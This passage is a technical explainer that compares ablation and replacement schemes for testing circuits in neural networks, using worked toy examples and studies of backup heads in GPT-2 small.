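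Oskin also tried a more natural background than zeros, using a linear map to estimate what each layer would have passed on if the removed components had only carried the existing state forward. This test used a different search from the one that found the sets of eight. The search needed a median of 18 components with the estimated background and 16 with zeros, which is some evidence that small sets can suffice without an empty background. However, the estimated background varies with the input, so it isn't a total ablation, and on a quarter of predictions it gave the right token with no components kept.

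### Training a network to work without its parts

Li and Janson note that zero ablation would measure deletion accurately in a network trained with dropout, because later layers would have learned to treat zero as missing information. Researchers use similar methods to measure the importance of a model's inputs.

However, this training produces a different network, which changes what researchers wanted to measure. It optimizes the network to perform well when components are missing, which reduces their measured importance. It also favors spreading computation across redundant components, such as the third module in Chan and colleagues' example. An error of 0.01 accurately describes how little that network loses without its second module, but the loss is so small only because dropout trained the network to work without that module.

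Chan and colleagues agree that dropout makes zero ablation somewhat more reasonable, but caution that researchers rarely know how a network handles missing components. Ordinary dropout also wouldn't prepare a network for most circuit tests. Dropout at a rate of 10% would switch off about 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at a time. The manual IOI circuit has 26 heads, so testing it means ablating the other 118, a combination that would almost never occur in training.

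Gao and colleagues also train new networks to make them easier to study, but they force most of the weights to be zero, which discourages a network from spreading one concept across many components. These networks are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such networks will ever match the most capable models. When they test a circuit, they also hold everything outside it at its mean, so the network still operates in states that training never covered.

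## The replacement schemes compared on one component

Retraining a network to tolerate missing parts changes it, so researchers who want to study an existing network still have to choose what to insert. A network with two components shows how much the choice can matter. Its input $u$ is +1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise. Components $A$ and $B$ both compute $u$, and the output is

$$y = B + c\,(A - B)^2.$$

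On every ordinary input, $A$ equals $B$, so the second term is zero and the network outputs $u$. Component $A$ therefore has no effect. We replace $A$, leave $B$ alone, and measure the squared difference from the intact output. If the correct answer is $u$, this is also the squared error, so causal scrubbing and optimal ablation use the same loss here.

A constant $a$ in place of $A$ adds $c(a-u)^2$ to the output. Its expected squared error is

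$$g(a) = c^2\left[0.75\,(a-1)^4 + 0.25\,(a+1)^4\right].$$

| Replacement for A | Expected squared error | Does A's value ever occur? | Does the pair (A, B) ever occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation from a random input | $6c^2$ | always | in 62.5% of runs |
| Mean, 0.5 | $1.31c^2$ | never | never |
| Zero | $c^2$ | never | never |
| Optimal constant, about 0.18 | $0.82c^2$ | never | never |
| Activation from an input with the same $u$ | 0 | always | always |

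Resampling draws the wrong sign in $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 37.5\%$ of runs. Each wrong sign adds $4c$ to the output, which gives a squared error of $16c^2$ in those runs and $6c^2$ on average over all runs. The mean is close to the common value, +1, but it is 1.5 away from −1, where the error is large because squared error grows with the fourth power of the distance. The optimal constant $a$ minimizes the average squared error over the two cases, so it satisfies $3(1-a)^3 = (1+a)^3$.

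Resampling inserts only values that $A$ takes, yet its error is about seven times that of the best constant, which $A$ never takes. Always inserting +1, the better of $A$'s two values, still gives an error of $4c^2$, nearly five times the minimum. Always inserting −1 gives $12c^2$, and resampling mixes the two values in the proportions in which $A$ takes them.

None of the total ablations gives the right answer, which is zero. $B$ already supplies everything the output needs, so deleting $A$'s information adds no error by itself. The whole $0.82c^2$ is spoofing, which remains even with the best constant. Increasing $c$ makes this error arbitrarily large without changing the network's behaviour on any ordinary input.

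Resampling among inputs with the same $u$ gives zero and produces only ordinary states, but it assumes that $A$ carries $u$. The replacement always equals the original activation, so the run doesn't change and the test can't fail, whether or not the network can do without $A$.

The schemes agree if we redraw the graph so that the difference $d = A - B$ is its own node. The activation of $d$ is zero on every input, so its zero, mean, resampled and optimal replacements are all zero, and replacing $d$ has no effect under any scheme. But a researcher has to know about the cancellation already to draw the graph this way.

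### What each scheme tests

The numbers differ because the schemes test different claims. The table adds counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a paired prompt.

| Scheme | Claim it tests | Guarantee | Realism it keeps | Typical false result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The network works with $A$ set to zero | None, unless training made zero neutral | None | The strange state makes $A$ look vital, or activates a backup | One altered run per prompt |
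| Mean | The network works with $A$'s average | Optimal if later computation is linear and its weights are independent of $A$, under squared error | Stays among the natural values but may equal none of them | The same as for zero | The same, plus runs to estimate the mean |
| Plain resampling | The network doesn't use $A$'s link to the current input | $A$'s values keep their usual frequencies | Marginal | False information makes a redundant component look vital | Two runs per prompt |
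| Counterfactual | The altered detail doesn't reach the output through $A$ | None in general | Marginal, with fewer conflicts than a random draw | Shared information hides $A$'s importance, or the other prompt's answer exaggerates it | Designing the pairs |
| Optimal constant | The network could do the task without $A$'s information | Smallest loss gap of any total ablation, if training finds the minimum | None | The constant activates a backup, so $A$ looks dispensable | Training for each component or circuit |
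| Causal scrubbing | Only the stated features matter at each node | Feature values that feed a node keep their joint distribution | Joint for those feature values, but not for all activations | A broken correlation makes a good hypothesis fail, or narrow classes make the test trivial | Exponential in the hypothesis's size at worst |

A low loss under resampling is good evidence that the network doesn't use what varies in $A$, because the output barely changes even though the resampled values contradict the rest of the network's state. A high loss is weaker evidence that it does, as the $6c^2$ shows.

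### Subspaces, prototypes and one constant per class

Li and Janson also propose tests that lie between optimal ablation and causal scrubbing. These tests keep part of an activation's information and set the rest by optimization.

To compare them, let $A = u + e$, where $e$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of $u$. $B$ still equals $u$, so the intact network outputs $u + ce^2$. The hypothesis that only $u$ matters in $A$ is now false, because the output also depends on $e$.

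One of Li and Janson's tests is for the claim that all the relevant information in $A$ lies in a subspace $W$, which is a chosen set of directions in the activation. It inserts

$$P_W A(x) + a^*,$$

where $P_W A(x)$ is the part of the activation in $W$, and $a^*$ is the best constant in the perpendicular directions. Suppose that $A$ stores $u$ and $e$ in perpendicular directions and later computation adds them. If $W$ is the direction of $u$, the test keeps $u$ and fixes $e$ at $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. The network then outputs $u + c/2$ on every input, and the squared error is $c^2/4$.

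Li and Janson acknowledge that ablation can already express this test, since a researcher could draw the two parts of $A$ as separate nodes and ablate only one. Causal scrubbing splits an activation in the same way when it keeps an estimate and resamples the residual. Here it would keep $u$ and take $e$ from a random input. Half of these draws are wrong, each with an error of $c^2$, so the average error is $c^2/2$, twice that of the best constant.

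A more permissive version tests whether $W$ can represent every activation well enough by training a separate replacement within $W$ for each input. Because this takes a lot of compute, Li and Janson suggest training a function that maps inputs to values in $W$, then estimating the function's error by training individual activations for a few inputs. The trained values don't have to match the part of $A$ that originally lay in $W$, so training could put the answer into $W$ even if $A$ never stored it there.

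The prototype test limits this freedom. It trains $k$ constants and, for each input, uses whichever gives the lowest loss:

$$\Delta_k = \min_{a_1,\ldots,a_k} \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{j} L(M_A(X,a_j),Y)\right].$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer. Li and Janson propose the test to check whether $A$ sorts inputs into a few classes and later computation depends only on the class. If the loss is close to zero, $k$ prototypes can replace all of $A$'s activations.

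With $k = 1$, this is optimal ablation measured against the correct answer. With more prototypes, the choice depends on the input, so the ablation is partial. The chosen index has $k$ possible values, so it can carry up to $\log_2 k$ bits about the input, which is 1 bit for two prototypes and 4 bits for sixteen. One bit is enough to specify the answer on a task with two answers. In the original example, $u$ contains only 0.81 bits, and the two prototypes +1 and −1 reduce the error from $0.82c^2$ to zero.

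The method picks whichever prototype gives the lowest loss on each input, regardless of $A$'s own activation. Suppose $A$ always outputs zero, the network adds $A$'s activation directly to its output, and that output is always zero. If the correct answers are +1 and −1 equally often, the prototypes +1 and −1 produce a perfect score, so $A$ appears to classify every input although it carries no information. Measuring the loss against the model's own output would avoid this mistake.

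A researcher can keep the advantages of trained constants without using the loss to choose which constant each input gets. The hypothesis sorts the inputs into equivalence classes by the value of a feature $u$, and training then finds one constant $a_v$ for each value $v$. On input $x$, the test inserts $a_{u(x)}$, which carries no information about $x$ beyond its class. In the example with $e$, the constants are about 1.71 for $u = +1$ and −0.29 for $u = -1$.

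The proof that no total ablation gives a lower loss than the optimal constant also applies within each class. For a single component, if training finds the optimal constant for each class, the loss is therefore no higher than with hypothesis-conditioned resampling or with one constant for all inputs.

| Replacement for $A = u + e$ | Information it keeps about the input | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
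| Activation from a random input | none | $9.5c^2$ |
| One optimal constant | none | $0.45c^2$ |
| Activation from an input with the same $u$ | $u$ | $0.5c^2$ |
| $u$ kept, best constant for $e$ | $u$ | $0.25c^2$ |
| One constant per value of $u$ | $u$ | $0.25c^2$ |
| Prototypes 0 and 1, the better one for each input | up to 1 bit | $0.125c^2$ |

Keeping $u$ reduces the error from $9.5c^2$ to $0.5c^2$ with resampling, and from $0.45c^2$ to $0.25c^2$ with constants. A researcher who compared only the single constant with conditioned resampling could miss this benefit, because the single constant discards $u$ and still has a slightly lower error than conditioned resampling, which keeps it.

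The prototypes do even better, but they don't divide the inputs by $u$. Prototype 0 gives the right output whenever $e = 1$, for either value of $u$. A low prototype loss therefore supports the claim that a few values are enough, but not any particular interpretation of the classes.

Per-class constants avoid that ambiguity, but as in causal scrubbing, the test is uninformative if every input has its own class. Small classes also leave little data for training the constants, so a researcher should check them on new inputs. As with optimal ablation, the constants may be values the component never produces.

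### How much the choice matters in practice

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared four replacement rules on a problem that single ablations handle badly. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, three name mover heads write the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the correct name's margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight documented backup heads increase their contribution.

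Gong and colleagues tried to find the eight backups among the other 141 heads. One method ranked each head by the effect of ablating it alone. Their own method ranked each head by how much that effect grew once the three name movers were removed. The table gives the probability that each method ranked a backup above a non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking method | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Gaussian noise |
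|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth in the effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The noise has the head's usual mean and spread. The resampled activation comes from one random prompt and position, and Gong and colleagues insert the same draw on every prompt, so it is a naturally occurring constant. They call their method conditional because it depends on other heads being absent. Unlike hypothesis-conditioned resampling, it doesn't match features.

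The choice of replacement changes the first ranking by up to 0.15, which could easily alter a conclusion, but changes the second by only 0.03. Changing the question raises the result by at least 0.22 under every replacement rule. The second ranking still isn't a reliable list of backups. With zeros as the replacement, only four of its top eight heads were documented backups.

No replacement rule can fully fix the single-head test. Gong and colleagues prove this with a network whose relevant output is $q + (1-q)b$, where $b$ is the backup's value, $q = 1$ while the primary path works, and $q = 0$ after we remove that path. While $q = 1$, the output is the same for any $b$, so replacing the backup with zero, a mean or an optimal constant can't distinguish it from a component that never matters.

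They also measured some of the damage that the backups compensate for. After removing the name movers, they held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run on the same prompt. The margin fell by another 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85, three times the 0.28 from removal alone.

Some comparisons lead to the same conclusion under different replacements. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether ablating a task's own circuit hurts that task more than ablating another task's circuit, using six tasks and five language models. For circuits of heads and MLPs found with EAP-IG, the difference under zero ablation averaged only 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that the circuits aren't specific to their tasks. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

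How researchers search for a circuit can matter more. The same paper compared EAP-IG with another method that estimates each component's importance. For a given task, the two methods' circuits shared an average of only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

The meaning of a replacement can also change from task to task. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) prunes a language model's edges while training a small set of added weights to reproduce the original output through the remaining edges. Every removed edge carries its activation from a paired prompt.

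When every edge carries the paired prompt's activation, the result is an ordinary run on that prompt. Its activations are all jointly realistic. How much damage this does depends on what the paired prompt implies:

| Task | Answer the paired prompt implies | Chance accuracy | Accuracy with every edge replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | neither of the two names | 50% | 48.5–55.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | the other verb form | 50% | 15–37.5% |
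| Repeated words | a different word | 5% | 0% |
| Docstring | a different argument | 25% | 0% |

The ranges cover eight models. On IOI, the paired prompt introduces a third name and gives no reason to prefer either candidate, so the replacement mostly deletes information. On the other tasks, the paired prompt supplies a wrong answer, and the model does worse than guessing. An accuracy of zero therefore shows that the model is answering the paired prompt rather than lacking information.

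Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the number of edges in a circuit depends on this choice of replacement. The dependence may be stronger than usual because the training adapts the model to having paired activations outside its circuit. A circuit trained this way could do worse when means or constants replace those activations, even if it describes the behaviour well.

Using two kinds of replacement on the same heads gives some protection. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, 2026) gave the language model Pythia-410M prompts with different proportions of the symbols B and C, and measured how the proportions changed its preference between two answer words. They set selected heads to zero to see how much of this change disappeared. Separately, they inserted the heads' average activations from prompts with the opposite proportions to see how closely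 this reproduced the change.

When all the Bs came first, ablating one head removed 91% of the effect, and inserting its average activations reproduced the effect with a score of 97%. When all the Cs came first, even ablating 12 heads removed only 66% of the effect, and inserting their averages scored only 76%. Li and colleagues use both tests because ablation can disrupt a response without showing what controls it, and inserting activations can change a response that the network normally produces by other means.

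In the original example with $A = B = u$, inserting activations in only one direction can wrongly suggest that $A$ carries the answer. Let $c = 0.5$. On an input with $u = -1$, inserting $A = +1$ changes the output to $-1 + 0.5 \times 4 = +1$, exactly what the other input produces. But inserting $A = -1$ when $u = +1$ changes the output to 3, further from −1 than before. Setting $A$ to zero gives outputs of 1.5 and −0.5, which still differ by 2. Testing both directions, or adding the ablation, shows that the conclusion is wrong. Li and colleagues report each direction separately because an average can hide a failure in one of them.

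### Choosing a scheme and interpreting disagreement

A trained constant suits the claim that a network could do a task nearly as well without a component's information. Plain resampling is a harsher test of the claim that the network doesn't respond to ordinary variation in that component. Testing the claim that a component matters only through a named feature requires a replacement that preserves that feature. Causal scrubbing can check such claims throughout the network at once. Per-class constants are more lenient and are better for estimating how much the feature leaves out in one component. Paired prompts suit claims about a specific detail, as long as the researcher knows whether the altered prompt removes the answer or implies another one.

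If resampling does much more damage than the optimal constant, either the resampled values insert false information or the constant has activated a backup. Holding suspected backups at their intact outputs, as Gong and colleagues did, helps distinguish these cases. If the loss rises, the backups were compensating, but if it falls, the result is ambiguous because the fixed components may have been reacting to a contradiction or passing on the ablated component's normal influence.

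A much higher loss with the mean than with the optimal constant suggests that later computation is nonlinear, or that it relies on the component more on some inputs than on others. If the losses are similar, either later computation is roughly linear or the training of the constant stopped near its starting point. Repeating the training from several other starting constants can help distinguish these cases.

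Plain resampling may also do great damage when conditioned resampling does almost none. The network may read the feature from that component, or it may only need the component to agree with another one. In the two-component example, we can separate these possibilities by replacing $A$ and $B$ together, with both activations taken from the same random input:

| Components replaced | Expected squared error | Error when $c = 1$ |
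|---|---|---|
| A | $6c^2$ | 6 |
| B | $1.5 + 6c^2$ | 7.5 |
| A and B, from the same input | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With $c = 1$, replacing both components does less damage than replacing either one, because they agree again. The remaining damage of 1.5 comes from giving the network the wrong $u$. In a real network, two components that normally push the output in opposite directions could produce the same pattern, so a researcher would have to check their separate contributions. Backups produce the reverse pattern. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.
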